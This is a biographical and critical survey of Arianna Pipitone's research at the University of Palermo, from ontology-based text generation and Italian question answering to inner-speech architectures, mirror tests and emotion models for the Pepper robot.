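# Arianna Pipitone: her career and her research on inner speech in robots

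## Education, research posts and work with Antonio Chella's laboratory

Arianna Pipitone is a computer engineer at the University of Palermo, in Sicily, who works on language, computer models of the mind and robots that talk to themselves. She began publishing in 2009, with work on software that finds, organises and produces text about a particular subject. She worked on such software until 2017 with Roberto Pirrone, her former doctoral tutor. In 2018 she began to publish with Antonio Chella, the head of the university's robotics laboratory. Most of their joint papers deal with inner speech, the sentences a robot produces for its own use. The papers examine what a robot can do with these sentences and how people react when they can hear them.

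### Inner speech, cognitive architectures and Pepper

People use inner speech, or silent talk with themselves, when they repeat a phone number in their heads while looking for a pen or tell themselves to slow down on an icy road. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that such talk starts out as conversation. Young children first use language with other people, then talk aloud to themselves while they play or work at a puzzle. During the early school years, this private speech gets quieter, uses fewer words and eventually becomes silent. If Vygotsky was right, the inner voice directs an adult's attention and action roughly as a parent's instructions once directed the child's.

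Alain Morin, a Canadian psychologist who later wrote a paper with Pipitone and Chella, connects inner speech with self-awareness. In his view, putting a feeling or an action into words makes it easier to examine, because a sentence such as "I was rude to him" puts some distance between the speaker and the thing described. It is unclear how much self-awareness depends on this, since some people report hardly any inner speech and do not obviously know themselves less well. The more practical uses of inner speech are less contentious. Sophia Corvaia's *Robots' Inner Speech Meets Theories of Emotion*, a Palermo doctoral thesis that Pipitone co-supervised, lists self-regulation, planning, problem-solving and emotional adjustment.

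For the Palermo robots, inner speech has a narrower, technical meaning. The system produces a sentence and takes it back in as input, as though it had heard the sentence from outside. It then retrieves related facts from memory, builds its next sentence from them, and repeats the process. When the robot says these sentences aloud to itself, this is called overt self-talk. Outer speech is what the robot says to its human partner. A bystander may not always be able to tell which of the two they are hearing.

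Pipitone and Chella place this kind of loop in a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of memory, perception, reasoning and action modules meant to model how a mind works. The modules and the routes between them stay the same from one task to the next, while the contents of memory change. An architecture is therefore both a piece of engineering and a hypothesis about thinking in general. ACT-R, a well-known framework for building such models, combines memory modules with if-then rules.

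Most of this work uses Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics. It is about 1.2 metres tall, with two arms, a wheeled base instead of legs and a tablet on its chest. SoftBank designed it to talk with people in places such as shops, so it suits research on conversation better than research on delicate handling. Running an architecture on a Pepper shows that the design works on a physical machine in the situation the researchers chose, but finding out how the robot's talk affects people requires a trial with participants.

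### Doctorate and academic posts

Pipitone earned her doctorate in computer engineering at Palermo, in the 23rd cycle (national intake) of the Italian doctoral system. Her thesis, *Integrating Ontology and Cognitive Linguistics for Natural Language Production and Understanding*, lists Pirrone as tutor and Salvatore Gaglio as coordinator of the doctoral programme. Dated 15 February 2012, it presents a program that turns an ontology (a machine-readable description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them) into ordinary sentences and, in reverse, interprets sentences in terms of the ontology (Pipitone, 2012). In the acknowledgements, she thanks Giuseppe Russo, a co-author on several of her earliest papers, as her first contact in the research group.

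Her first degree is harder to establish. The title page has "Ing.", the Italian title for an engineer, before her name, but it does not give a university, year or branch of engineering, and neither do her staff profiles.

Her time at the National Research Council of Italy (CNR) is also undated. The staff page *Arianna Pipitone* at ICAR, the council's institute for high-performance computing and networking, lists her as a research fellow in Palermo, in the Cognitive Systems for Robotics group. The group's name fits her work on robots better than her earlier work on text, but that is weak evidence for dating the fellowship.

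On 30 November 2021 the University of Palermo (2021) declared Pipitone the winner of a competition for one full-time, fixed-term research post in its Department of Humanities. The university had opened the competition on 6 October, under a funding line for research contracts on innovation. The post was "type a", the more junior of the two kinds of fixed-term researcher that Italian law then provided for. Its disciplinary code, ING-INF/05 (information processing systems), is also on the title page of her thesis, so her formal field stayed the same when she moved to a humanities department.

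A second competition followed in June 2024, also in information processing systems at the Department of Humanities, this time for two tenure-track researchers. Italy introduced this grade in 2022, and researchers who pass the university's evaluation can become associate professors. The selection board submitted its papers on 30 October 2024, and the University of Palermo then named Andrea Melis and Pipitone as the winners.

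Pipitone is a researcher at the University of Palermo, but it is unconfirmed whether she holds the tenure-track contract for which she won the competition. After a board meeting in January 2025, the university declared Alberto Falcone a further winner of the same competition, and after another meeting in March it added Reza Shahbazian, making four winners for two posts. Perhaps one or both of the original winners turned the job down, or perhaps the university found money for extra posts; the decrees don't include a reason. Her university publication page, *PIPITONE, Arianna*, lists her in the Department of Humanities without a grade, and the programme of a public event in December 2025 lists her only as "Researcher".

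### From Pirrone's group to the RoboticsLab

Chella's laboratory, the RoboticsLab, belongs to the Department of Engineering. The University of Palermo's information sheet, *Laboratorio di Robotica*, lists its main equipment as two Peppers, one NAO (a smaller humanoid that walks on two legs) and a set of computer workstations. The laboratory's projects include a robot that conducts an orchestra, a robot companion for healthy ageing that would also help with physiotherapy, and an avatar that acts as the alter ego of a social media influencer. It also studies artificial consciousness, the sense of self and inner speech in robots, and the ethics of AI and robotics.

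Pirrone runs a separate laboratory one floor up in the same building, the *Laboratorio di Interazione Uomo-Macchina* (human-machine interaction laboratory), or CHILab. According to the University of Palermo's sheet on the laboratory, it now applies AI mainly to health and the life sciences. In 2016, Pipitone, Pirrone and Giuseppe Tirone entered ChiLab4It, a question-answering system named after the laboratory, in an Italian competition.

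Her publication record shows that she moved from working with Pirrone to working with Chella around 2018. The computer science bibliography dblp, under *Arianna Pipitone*, lists fifteen of her papers from 2009 to 2017. Pirrone co-wrote all of them and Chella none. It lists fourteen journal and conference papers from 2018 to March 2026, all co-written with Chella and none with Pirrone. A few missing items would not change so consistent a pattern, though the bibliography is incomplete. It omits book chapters, for example, and a 2025 journal article that Pipitone wrote with Corvaia and Chella. The university's own list is longer, at 43 records.

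The first joint paper with Chella, in 2018, was about teams of humans and robots, and its other authors were Francesco Lanza and Valeria Seidita. Inner speech enters the titles in 2019, with one paper on a calculus for it and another, by the same four people, at a symposium on conscious AI systems. After that the circle of co-authors widened in a way that tracks the questions the group was asking:

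- Morin and Famira Racy joined Pipitone and Chella in 2020 for a paper on developing self-awareness in robots.
- Antonella D'Amico worked with them from 2021 on whether a robot's inner speech affects human trust.
- Angelo Cangelosi was a co-author in 2023, when the subject was emotion.
- John Sullins wrote a 2024 chapter with Chella and Pipitone on inner dialogue as a step towards artificial phronesis, or practical wisdom.

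Author order is a rough guide to who did what, and here it suggests that Pipitone's share of the work grew. Chella is listed first on the two 2020 journal articles about the architecture and about self-awareness. Pipitone is listed first on four of the next six in dblp, including the 2021 article on a robot and the mirror test and both 2026 articles.

### Doctoral supervision and workshop editing

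Pipitone has co-supervised two doctoral theses, one before the change and one after it. Tirone (2018), in *Software Architectures For Human-Machine Interaction Using Natural Language*, developed a question-answering model, QuASIt, that he had already published with Pipitone and Pirrone. Edoardo Ardizzone was his tutor, and Pirrone and Pipitone were co-tutors. In his acknowledgements, Tirone credits Pipitone with laying the foundations of the research in her earlier work and then pursuing the idea with him. The thesis supports his account. Its background chapter covers Fluid Construction Grammar, the grammar system at the centre of Pipitone's own thesis, and Tirone spent some months in Brussels with Luc Steels, who started that system.

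Tirone's thesis, dated 23 February 2018, also names both Pipitone and Chella, about when their joint papers begin. Chella was then coordinator of the doctoral programme. Tirone mentions conversation between humans and robots as one possible application of QuASIt. These details do not explain why Pipitone changed collaborators, but they make the change seem less abrupt than the list of co-authors would suggest, since a program that understands and produces sentences is a large part of what a talking robot needs.

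For Corvaia's doctoral thesis, by contrast, Chella was the supervisor and Pipitone the co-supervisor. The thesis, from the 37th doctoral cycle and the academic year 2025–2026, is entirely part of the inner speech programme. Corvaia adds models of emotion to the inner speech loop, so that the robot talks itself through a situation and arrives at an emotional response, and then applies the work to a robot that helps a nurse prepare for surgery. Pipitone and Chella co-wrote all four papers the thesis draws on, and Pipitone is first author on two, so their role was much closer to joint research than to supervision at a distance.

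She also co-edited the proceedings of the first two editions of AIxPAC, a workshop on artificial intelligence for perception and artificial consciousness held alongside the annual conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. The workshop took place in Rome on 8 November 2023 and in Bolzano on 28 November 2024. Alessandro Bruno, Riccardo Manzotti, Agnese Augello, Pier Luigi Mazzeo and Filippo Vella edited both volumes with her, joined by Chella in 2023 and Giuseppe Mazzola in 2024. The Rome volume includes a paper Pipitone co-wrote on artificial morality in the metaverse, which takes the Talking Cricket as its model.

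### The humanities lab and the December 2025 event

Within the Department of Humanities, Pipitone works in the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Humanities Lab (AIRH). Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Culture meets robots in Palermo*, the announcement of an event at the university on 3 December 2025, gives this affiliation and lists her as speaking on applied research projects in the digital humanities. The other Palermo speakers included three doctoral students, whose work on digitised cultural heritage, on social robots and accessible communication, and on AI for the inclusion of local communities gives some idea of what such projects involve.

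The event was the eighth stop of DisclAImer, a series of public meetings on AI run by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, the computing consortium Cineca and the foundation. The linguist Vera Gheno and the novelist Paolo Giordano discussed language, creativity and AI. Giordano warned against handing too much thinking and creative responsibility to an algorithm, while Gheno thought the main difficulty was learning to ask good questions of generative models. Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Challenge on four case studies* reports that Pipitone discussed the 2021 table-setting experiment, in which Pepper reasoned aloud, and that the discussion turned to how AI can support humanists' work. In the afternoon, sixty students tackled four exercises set by other lecturers, on subjects ranging from machine translation to imitating eighteenth-century painting.

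The foundation went further when it announced the event, presenting the 2021 study as the first time Pepper had made its thinking audible and as a forerunner of changes that generative AI has since brought. The second claim is publicity, because Pepper voiced sentences from a purpose-built loop inside a cognitive architecture. The foundation offers no evidence that this work influenced the large language models behind today's generative systems.

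## Research on language and ontologies, 2009 to 2017

### TutorJ and the search for missing knowledge

Pipitone's first papers came from work on TutorJ, a tutoring program that Pirrone's group built for students of the programming language Java and later adapted to the arts. TutorJ held a conversation with the student and took its facts from an ontology. *Acquisition of New Knowledge to Manage Conversation in TutorJ* (Pirrone, Cannella and colleagues, 2009), which Pipitone co-wrote, addressed two problems. Well-known chatbots such as ELIZA answered each message with a stock reply and had no plan for the conversation, and an ontology could not be used to answer questions about things its designers had left out.

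TutorJ's Chat Agent planned conversations by combining fixed replies with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the current situation is uncertain (here, what the student wants). An action could serve an immediate goal, completed in a single turn, or a goal for the whole conversation. *Intelligent Agents supporting user interactions within self regulated learning processes* (Bentivoglio, Bonura and colleagues, 2010) also describes the agent's memory. Working memory held the latest input and the state of the conversation, and long-term memory held the procedures for conducting conversations.

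The Content Agent maintained the ontology. When a student seemed unhappy with the material, it opened a wiki page, used the table of contents to find a promising section and searched the text for useful sentence patterns. It then compared what it had found with the topics already in the ontology and added the new knowledge. Bentivoglio and colleagues do not explain how the program recognised an unhappy student, and they report no trial with real students, so it is unclear how well the system taught.

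Pipitone seems to have worked mostly on the wiki part of TutorJ. Cannella and Pirrone (2009) wrote *Managing Conversation Uncertainty in TutorJ*, on the dialogue, without her. She co-wrote *Acquisition of New Knowledge In TutorJ* (Russo, Pipitone and Pirrone, 2009), which concentrated on turning outside material into ontology entries. Pipitone (2012) describes the Wikipedia work as the first step towards her doctoral thesis.

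Her example is the Wikipedia page on the painter Gustav Klimt. The program matches the section "Early life and education" to the concept Life in an art ontology. That concept has a property called "father", with a note that its value must be a proper noun. The program finds a sentence containing the word "father", labels each word with its part of speech, picks out "Ernst Klimt" and tags the name on the page as the father. The same sentence mentions Bohemia, also a proper noun, and the rule as Pipitone states it gives no reason to choose one over the other. A larger drawback, which she does point out, is that someone has to add these notes to every new ontology by hand.

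### From triples to sentences

The thesis replaces the notes with general rules. An ontology stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as *book, year, 1990*. An English speaker would say that the book came out in 1990 or that someone wrote it then, but the triple contains neither verb.

Pipitone's solution comes from Construction Grammar, a family of linguistic theories that treat the construction, a pairing of a meaning and a form, as the basic unit of language. A construction can be a single word or a whole sentence pattern. Steels's system, Fluid Construction Grammar, implements the theory in software. To produce a sentence, the software looks for constructions whose meanings match the intended meaning and adds their forms to the sentence. It uses the same constructions to parse a sentence, or work out its meaning, by matching their forms to the sentence and collecting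 their meanings.

The thesis program builds these constructions from an ontology in four steps:

1. It rewrites the triple as linked logical statements. For *book, year, date* these are (C1 book), (C2 date) and (P1 book year date), where C marks a class of things and P a property. Without the P statement, the program would have two classes and no connection between them.
2. It compiles a list of possible wordings for each part, using WordNet, a dictionary and thesaurus in database form, and FrameNet, a database of situations and the words that evoke them. If the property's name is a verb, the program adds synonyms and related words. If the name is a noun, like "year", it looks for a verb in the dictionary definition of the subject. The definition of "book" contains "has been published", so that phrase goes on the list.
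3. It makes a construction from each wording. The constructions on one list share a meaning and differ in form.
4. It adds a grammatical construction that puts the parts in order: subject, verb, object.

Some wordings appear on more than one list. "Was written" can introduce either a date or an author, as in "*The First Man in Rome* was written in 1990" and "was written by Colleen McCullough". The program tells the two apart by what follows, since 1990 is a year, McCullough is a person, and the ontology specifies which kind of value each property takes.

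Pipitone works through the triple *Mary, work-organization, University*. "Mary" has only one construction, because a proper name has no synonyms. "University" also has constructions for "college" and "faculty", and the relation has constructions for "works" and "employer", among others. The software uses these constructions to parse "Mary works for University of Sheffield".

A second screenshot has the caption "Mary works University of Sheffield", without the "for". The caption describes it as another parse, but the main text describes the two screenshots as parsing and production, so the shorter sentence may be the program's own output. Pipitone does not discuss the missing word, but her design makes it fairly unimportant. Her simplified sentence pattern treats prepositions as part of the verb, and the program uses the types of the things on either side of the verb to determine the meaning.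 It can therefore handle clumsy input, but it can also produce clumsy sentences and could go wrong where only the preposition separates two meanings.

### Two tests of the thesis program

Pipitone tested parsing on Wikipedia biographies of artists, using an art ontology that her group had built. She first checked whether the program ranked the most common wordings highest. The charts in her thesis cover six relations on 20 pages from a set of about 100, and she reports that the rankings followed actual usage. For example, writers nearly always use "born" to say where an artist came from, and hardly ever "birth place".

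She then judged the program's tags by hand on 100 pages to measure precision, the share of its tags that were correct, and recall, the share of all the correct tags that it found. Precision was higher when the program stopped at the first wording it found than when it searched for the entire list, since the rarer wordings often turned up in sentences about something else. Both results are in charts, without numbers in the text. The recall measure was harsh because Pipitone counted everything a human reader could have understood from the page, including facts for which the ontology had no place.

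The test of sentence production used an Italian ontology describing groups of connected clients, which came from the Consorzio Operativo Monte dei Paschi di Siena, part of a bank. Here precision meant the share of the program's sentences that were true according to the ontology. Grammatical errors did not count against a sentence if a person could still understand it. The thesis includes a chart of precision but not the number of sentences or the recall, so the test is closer to a demonstration than a measurement.

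For this test, Pipitone also gave each wording a weight, meant to reflect how likely a speaker is to use it. She wanted the weights to decrease down the list and add up to 1. The formula for the wording in position *i* on a list of *n* is then 2(*n* − *i* + 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)), which gives three wordings weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The thesis has *n* + *i* − 1 instead of *n* − *i* + 1, presumably by mistake, which would give more weight to wordings lower on the list.

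Pipitone is only partly right in arguing that the method works for any subject and any language, because the vocabulary comes from the ontology. The bank test needed an Italian version of WordNet, and someone still had to enter details such as grammatical gender by hand. The program could not interpret a user's question itself, so it relied on PANTO, an existing tool that turned the question into a database query. It also could not handle pronouns that referred back to an earlier sentence.

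### Chatbots and question answering in Italian

*I-ChatbIT* (Pipitone, Cannella and Pirrone, 2014) presents a chatbot for Italian that treats its knowledge as a network and searches for the part that matches the user's question. The chatbot then uses Fluid Construction Grammar to word its reply. It chooses between possible answers using commonsense knowledge attached to the adverbs in the question.

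*QuASIt* (Pipitone, Tirone and Pirrone, 2016) applied a similar approach to the Italian edition of DBpedia, a large ontology derived from Wikipedia. Tirone illustrates it with the question "Quando è morto Riccardo Zandonai?" ("When did Riccardo Zandonai die?"). The program labels the parts of speech and fits the sentence to a general question pattern consisting of a question word, a verb and a topic. It then finds Zandonai in DBpedia and looks for properties whose names share a stem with "morto" (died). It finds two, place of death and year of death. The construction for "quando" (when) lists the properties that can answer a "when" question. Place of death is not among them, so the program returns the year.

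The reply is just the year, so QuASIt does less here than the thesis program, which tried to produce sentences. But when the ontology has no answer, QuASIt searches a text for the sentence most similar to the question or, in a multiple-choice test, to one of the answers. The similarity score is the number of matching words, minus small penalties for words that have no match and for words in a different order.

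Tirone tested QuASIt on two sets of Italian reading-comprehension questions with five possible answers each. It answered 40 of 120 correctly (33%) on the 2011 set and 46 of 160 (29%) on the 2012 set, where guessing would give 20%. The only other Italian system he found for comparison averaged 30%, and reached 35% on the 2012 set after special tuning. Tirone had also used these questions to choose the weights of the two penalties, but this is unlikely to have raised QuASIt's scores much, because accuracy using only the supplied texts stayed between 22% and 26% across a hundred combinations of weights.

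The group had more success with a narrower task. The 2016 edition of EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, included a competition to match customers' questions with the frequently asked questions (FAQs) of Acquedotto Pugliese, a water company. *ChiLab4It System in the QA4FAQ Competition*, by Pipitone, Tirone and Pirrone, describes their entry, a version of QuASIt that treats each FAQ as a text to search. The paper gives the number of FAQs as about 470, while Tirone's thesis gives it as 406.

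ChiLab4It scores an FAQ's question, answer and tags separately and adds up the scores. When one customer asked at what hours they could call the freephone number ("numero verde", literally "green number"), the best match was an FAQ about that number's hours, which scored just under 4 for its question, 3 for its answer and 3 for its tags. When the program searches the answer, it also tries Wiktionary synonyms for every sense of a word. For "numero" these include words for a clown, and for "verde" words for pale and environmentalist. The synonyms improved the results for the answers, but Pipitone and colleagues found that for the questions and tags they only brought in more irrelevant FAQs.

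ChiLab4It won, and it was the only entry to beat the organisers' baseline, a standard search method. The best rival scored 0.3746. The official measure, c@1, is the share of questions for which the first result is correct, with some credit for leaving a question unanswered instead of getting it wrong. Tirone also gives the results on other measures, where the baseline did better:

| Measure | ChiLab4It | Baseline |
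|---|---|---|
| c@1 (official score) | 0.4439 | 0.4076 |
| Mean average precision | 0.5149 | 0.5190 |
| Recall in the first five results | 0.6485 | 0.6805 |
| Recall in the first ten results | 0.7343 | 0.7898 |

ChiLab4It ranked the right FAQ first more often than the baseline did, but the baseline was better at getting it onto the first page of results. The top result matters more for a customer who wants one answer, but ChiLab4It's was wrong more than half the time.

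In 2017 the same three authors adapted QuASIt to find names in English tweets and link them to DBpedia. Hashtags run words together, so the program split them with a method Pipitone had helped develop in 2013 for run-together names in ontologies. On data from a 2016 competition, QuASIt scored 0.5227, which put it second when Tirone compared it with the competition's five teams. The winner scored 0.5486 but, unlike QuASIt, needed training examples.

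Large language models have since changed the task, because they learn to parse and produce sentences from vast amounts of text and need no hand-written constructions. But one of Tirone's arguments for the older approach still holds fairly well. A program that takes its answer from a particular place in an ontology can show the user where it came from.

### Ontologies and databases

Pipitone and Pirrone also worked on linking ontologies to databases. Companies keep most of their data in databases, which designers plan with entity-relationship diagrams. These diagrams show the things a database covers, their attributes and the links between them. An ontology can express more than such a diagram, so a conversion tends to lose information, and doing it by hand is slow and expensive. *A Hidden Markov Model for Automatic Generation of ER Diagrams from OWL Ontology* (Pipitone and Pirrone, 2014)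 presents a probabilistic method for the conversion. A hidden Markov model infers a hidden sequence from an observed one. Here the observed sequence is the statements of the ontology, and the model estimates the most likely sequence of diagram elements behind them. Two papers with Francesca Anastasio in 2016 extended the method to conversion in the other direction and to matching an existing ontology with an existing diagram. The method is related to Pipitone's work on language because the model treats a diagram as a sentence with its own grammar. In her thesis, she had already planned to convert database diagrams into ontologies so that her program could talk about the contents of a database.

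### Links with the later work on robots

Several features of these systems return in the work with Chella, though this is an interpretation of the papers, not Pipitone's own account. Most obviously, the robot also keeps its knowledge as explicit symbols. TutorJ had already divided its memory into working and long-term parts and planned a dialogue over several turns. The inner speech loop also runs in both directions, like the thesis's constructions, but this similarity in design is not evidence of shared software.

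The closest link to the later work with Chella is that these programs checked for gaps in their own knowledge. TutorJ searched a wiki when its material was insufficient, and QuASIt searched a text when the ontology had no answer. *Knowledge acquisition through introspection in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2018), from the first year of the work with Chella, describes a robot that infers whether it already has a concept for something in its surroundings and, if not, relates a new concept to the others. The paper calls this introspection and "a kind of self-consciousness". Pipitone had already written in the introduction to her thesis that systems use their internal knowledge "to become more self-aware" and to infer new knowledge from outside sources.

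## Models of inner speech and the claim of robot self-awareness

### A robot that checks what it knows

Chella, Lanza and colleagues designed their method of introspection for robots that work in teams with people (*Knowledge acquisition through introspection in Human-Robot Cooperation*, 2018). *Self-Consciousness and Theory of Mind for a Robot Developing Trust Relationships* (Chella, 2019), the final report on a project for the US Air Force, gives an example of what appears to be the same method.

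The researchers made Pepper's self-diagnosis software report a fault in a part, which they took to be the CPU, the robot's main processor. The ontology had entries for the battery, the camera and the memory, but none for a CPU. The program compared "CPU" with every label in the ontology, using a similarity score that gave spelling a weight of 0.7 and meaning a weight of 0.3. No label scored above 0.9, which would have meant that the concept was already in the ontology, so the program looked for the best place to add it. It filed the CPU under "Processor", which came first with 0.047, ahead of "Camera" with 0.032. In other trials it filed a kiwi under fruit and a frog under animals.

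Chella suggests that the robot's introspection might take the form of the questions "Do I know such entity?" and "What is this entity?". The questions are his interpretation, since the program compared labels and did not need to produce either sentence. He calls the process self-consciousness because it yields facts about what the robot does and doesn't know. This is a weak sense of the word, and a library catalogue that shows no entries for an author would come close to meeting it. The method also handles the robot's own parts, such as the processor, in the same way as other objects, such as the kiwi.

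### The inner speech loop

The sentences came a year later, in *Inner Speech for a Self-Conscious Robot* (Pipitone, Lanza and colleagues, 2019), which combined two existing models. One was the Standard Model of the Mind, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom had proposed in 2017 as common ground for cognitive architectures. It has modules for perception and action, a working memory, and long-term memories for facts and procedures. The other was the psychologist Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, in which a phonological loop keeps words in mind. The loop has an inner ear, called the phonological store, where words fade after a second or two, and an inner voice that silently repeats them before they fade.

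The Palermo architecture has one perception channel for the outside world and another for the robot's body, emotions and goals. The researchers distinguish thoughts by where their information comes from, associating the first channel with "conscious thoughts" and the second with "self-conscious thoughts".

Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, follow the loop through an example in which Pepper looks at a table with fruit and cutlery on it:

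1. The vision system detects an apple and produces the labels "apple", "round" and "green". The phonological store takes "apple" first because it arrived first. From here on, the system treats the label as if someone in the room had said the word.
2. The central executive, the module that runs the loop, looks up "apple" in long-term memory and composes the phrase "apple is a fruit".
3. The covert articulator, the robot's inner voice, sends the phrase back to the phonological store. It can do this silently, or Pepper can say the phrase aloud and take it in again through perception.
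4. The central executive treats the phrase as new input. Oranges are also fruit, so it composes "orange is a fruit" and expects to find an orange on the table.
5. Pepper looks for an orange and finds one. The label "orange" starts another round, which produces "knife", and Pepper finds a knife too.

The program moved from apples to oranges by following a rule that the researchers wrote, and from fruit to cutlery by using a small neural network trained on pairs of things found together, such as an apple and a knife. The vision system could not handle ambiguous objects, and the program worked only for this simplified scene. The paper describes what Pepper produced but gives no number of trials or success rate, so it demonstrates only that the loop can run on a robot.

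An ordinary program could get from apples to oranges without composing a sentence, so it is unclear what the loop adds. Earlier simulations by other researchers suggest that it can help. For example, Robert Clowes and Anthony Morse found that simulated agents evolved to perform a task in fewer generations when they received their own output words as input. But Chella and Pipitone (2019) point out in *A Cognitive Architecture for Inner Speech* that nobody knew why this worked. The apple example also includes no version without the loop for comparison.

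Their own demonstration in that paper is closer to Pipitone's earlier question-answering systems. Pepper faces a red, a yellow and a green box, and someone asks, "Where is the green box?" The researchers had labelled "where" by hand with words common in answers to such questions, including "on", "left" and "right". The first round of the loop adds these words to the question. The second retrieves two stored facts, that the green box is on the yellow one and to the right of the red one. Another round finds nothing new, so Pepper says the answer aloud. QuASIt had handled "quando" similarly.

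The retrieval rule in the paper is too loose to give this result. It returns any fact that shares a word with the current phrase, and every stored fact contains the word "box". Presumably the program also required the word "green".

### From "grasp apple" to "I grasp apple"

The claim about self-awareness is based on a third scenario in the 2020 paper. When Pepper watches a person pick up an apple, the loop produces "forearm is moving", "upper arm is moving", "arm is moving", "arm holds apple" and "grasp apple". When Pepper picks up the apple, the sequence is the same except that it begins with "my forearm is moving" and ends with "I grasp apple". Chella and colleagues call this "a simple form of self-awareness" because the robot's inner speech is about its own actions.

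The system uses "my" because data from the arm's motor sensors and the camera together show that the moving arm belongs to the robot. In this example, inner speech therefore expresses a distinction that the system has already made from sensor data. Putting it into words may still be useful, since the next round of the loop can draw on it.

The argument for expecting more from inner speech comes from psychology. Morin's evidence includes patients who lost their inner speech after a brain injury and also became less self-aware. These cases suggest that inner speech supports self-awareness in people, who also have many other mental processes. They are much weaker evidence that adding inner speech to a robot would make it self-aware. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Morin and Racy worked on the psychology, while Pipitone contributed the architecture and ran the robot experiments.

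### A calculus for talking to oneself

In *A Calculus for Robot Inner Speech and Self-Awareness* (2019), Pipitone and Chella tried to state Morin's theory in formal logic. They started from the event calculus, a system for reasoning about fluents, which are statements whose truth can change over time. For example, "the cup is on the table" stops being true when someone moves the cup. They added inner fluents, such as the state of one of the robot's components, and defined the robot's awareness as the set of currently true fluents that it knows about.

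Their notation for inner speech is neat. The expression S(*a*, *b*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* tells agent *b* the fact φ at time *t*. If the speaker and the listener are the same, this becomes S(*a*, *a*, *t*, φ), and the agent is talking to itself. Three further rules express Morin's theory:

- Focusing on something triggers inner speech about it.
- Inner speech about something makes the agent aware of it.
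- While the agent remains aware of something, inner speech about it occurs.

The third rule has a misprint. Its formula means that the awareness has ended, but according to the explanation below it, the awareness has continued.

In the worked example, a robot *a* is moving an object *o* when it sees itself in a mirror. This makes it focus on itself, which triggers inner speech with the content {*a*, grasp, *o*}. The robot becomes aware of itself, the action and the object. If φ is the fact that *a* is grasping *o*, the robot now has the self-knowledge K_self(*a*, *t*, φ). A last rule then derives K_self(*a*, *t*, K_self(*a*, *t*, φ)), meaning that the robot knows that it knows φ. Logicians call this positive introspection and use it in models of ideal reasoners without implying that those reasoners are conscious.

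Pipitone and Chella call the example a simulation, but it is a derivation on paper. They leave open how a robot would come up with questions such as "What am I doing?" or find the answers. The rules also make inner speech automatic, since any perception involves focusing on something and focusing triggers inner speech. A robot that followed them literally would become aware of everything it perceived.

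The derivation assumes that the robot sees *itself* in the mirror. It shows what would follow from self-recognition, given the rules, but does not explain how the robot recognizes itself.

### The mirror test

In the usual mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks the face of an animal or small child and watches how the subject responds to a mirror. Touching the mark counts as a pass. Hoffmann and Outrata (2020) note in *Robot in the mirror* that naming oneself can count too.

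Robots have usually attempted the mirror test by matching movement to vision. *BrainCog* (2022) describes an experiment in which three identical robots move their arms at random in front of a mirror. Each robot first learns how the angle of its arm corresponds to the angle it sees. In the test, it predicts what its movement should look like and picks the reflection that best matches the prediction.

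In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) set out to show that a robot could reliably recognise itself by reasoning in words. The robot turns its sensor signals into symbols, talks to itself about them, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself.

Chella's book *Può un robot emozionarsi?* ("Can a robot feel emotions?", 2026) gives an example of such reasoning from a mirror test in which Pepper wears a surgical mask, though this may not be the trial from the 2021 paper. Manzotti (2026) quotes part of the monologue in *Il robot emozionato*, a review of the book for the magazine Doppiozero. Pepper detects a figure that seems to be a robot like itself. It then reasons that, since the figure is its own reflection, the mask must also be on its own face, and that it should look into the discrepancy. The quoted passage leaves out the decisive step, in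 which Pepper would identify the similar robot as its own reflection.

When a robot reasons in words, a person can read its argument and find the step that went wrong. The robot can also use general knowledge, such as what mirrors do. But words alone would not be enough in the experiment with three identical robots, because "a robot like me" describes all of them. The system would also have to detect which robot moved when it did, or which one had a distinctive mark, so it would depend on much the same comparison as the older method.

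Even passing the test would not settle the question of self-awareness. Hoffmann and Outrata cite the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thinks self-awareness comes in degrees and objects to using the test to separate species that have it from species that lack it.

### Emotion

*Inner Speech and Extended Consciousness* (Corvaia, Pipitone and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to emotion, using the theory of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. In the later version, *Inner Speech and Damasio's Theory for Modelling Robot's Emotions* (Corvaia, Pipitone and Chella, 2025), emotions come from the interplay between bodily sensations and thought, and the inner speech loop supplies the thought. According to the abstract, the model makes a real robot "able to experience emotions".

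In *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion*, Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella (2026) drew on a different theory, in which a person's emotion depends on how they appraise a situation. In their example, a person tells the robot to take the plate. The first round of inner speech brings up the plate's position in the left box. The next adds that the robot would use its left arm and that the plate is hot. Later rounds add how likely the event is, that the speaker's voice is calm and that the room is quiet. The loop stops when it finds nothing new, and it never goes more than two steps from the concepts the command first activated.

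The program then calculates how likely a bad outcome is, how much the robot could control it, how much other people or events could change it, and how desirable it is. These values determine how pleasant and intense the emotion is, and the program selects happiness, sadness, fear, anger or disgust.

One of the inputs is a measure of disorder in the surroundings:

*k* = −α + β + γ

Here α is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and β and γ are the emotions in the partner's face and voice, each from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A quiet room with a cheerful partner gives *k* = 2, and a very noisy room with an upset partner gives *k* = −3. Pipitone and colleagues call *k* "entropy" and write that higher values mean more disorder, but in their formula higher values mean less disorder.

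They tested the model on simulated stressful situations and compared its output with trends from a clinical questionnaire about how people cope with stress. They report that the model produced the expected patterns and in many cases did better than EMA, a widely used computer model of emotion. Because they designed the formulas to reproduce the human trends, the comparison checks only that the design worked. To find out whether the model predicts human emotions, they would need to test it on situations that they didn't use to design it.

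### Inner speech with language models

Language models can produce a running commentary without a hand-built ontology. *MIRROR* (2025) describes a system with a component called the Talker that acts as its voice, and two others that handle its inner monologue and overall control. All the components refer to the system as "I". The paper predicts that if this framing helps the system regulate itself, its behaviour should be more coherent than with a third-person commentary.

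Two other papers apply inner speech to robots. *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (2025) is about a robot that gives dietary advice, and *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) combines inner speech with a lasting memory. Both cite the Palermo group's work alongside research on step-by-step reasoning in language models. These two papers and *MIRROR* are evidence of wider interest in the idea, but Pipitone is not confirmed as an author of any of them.

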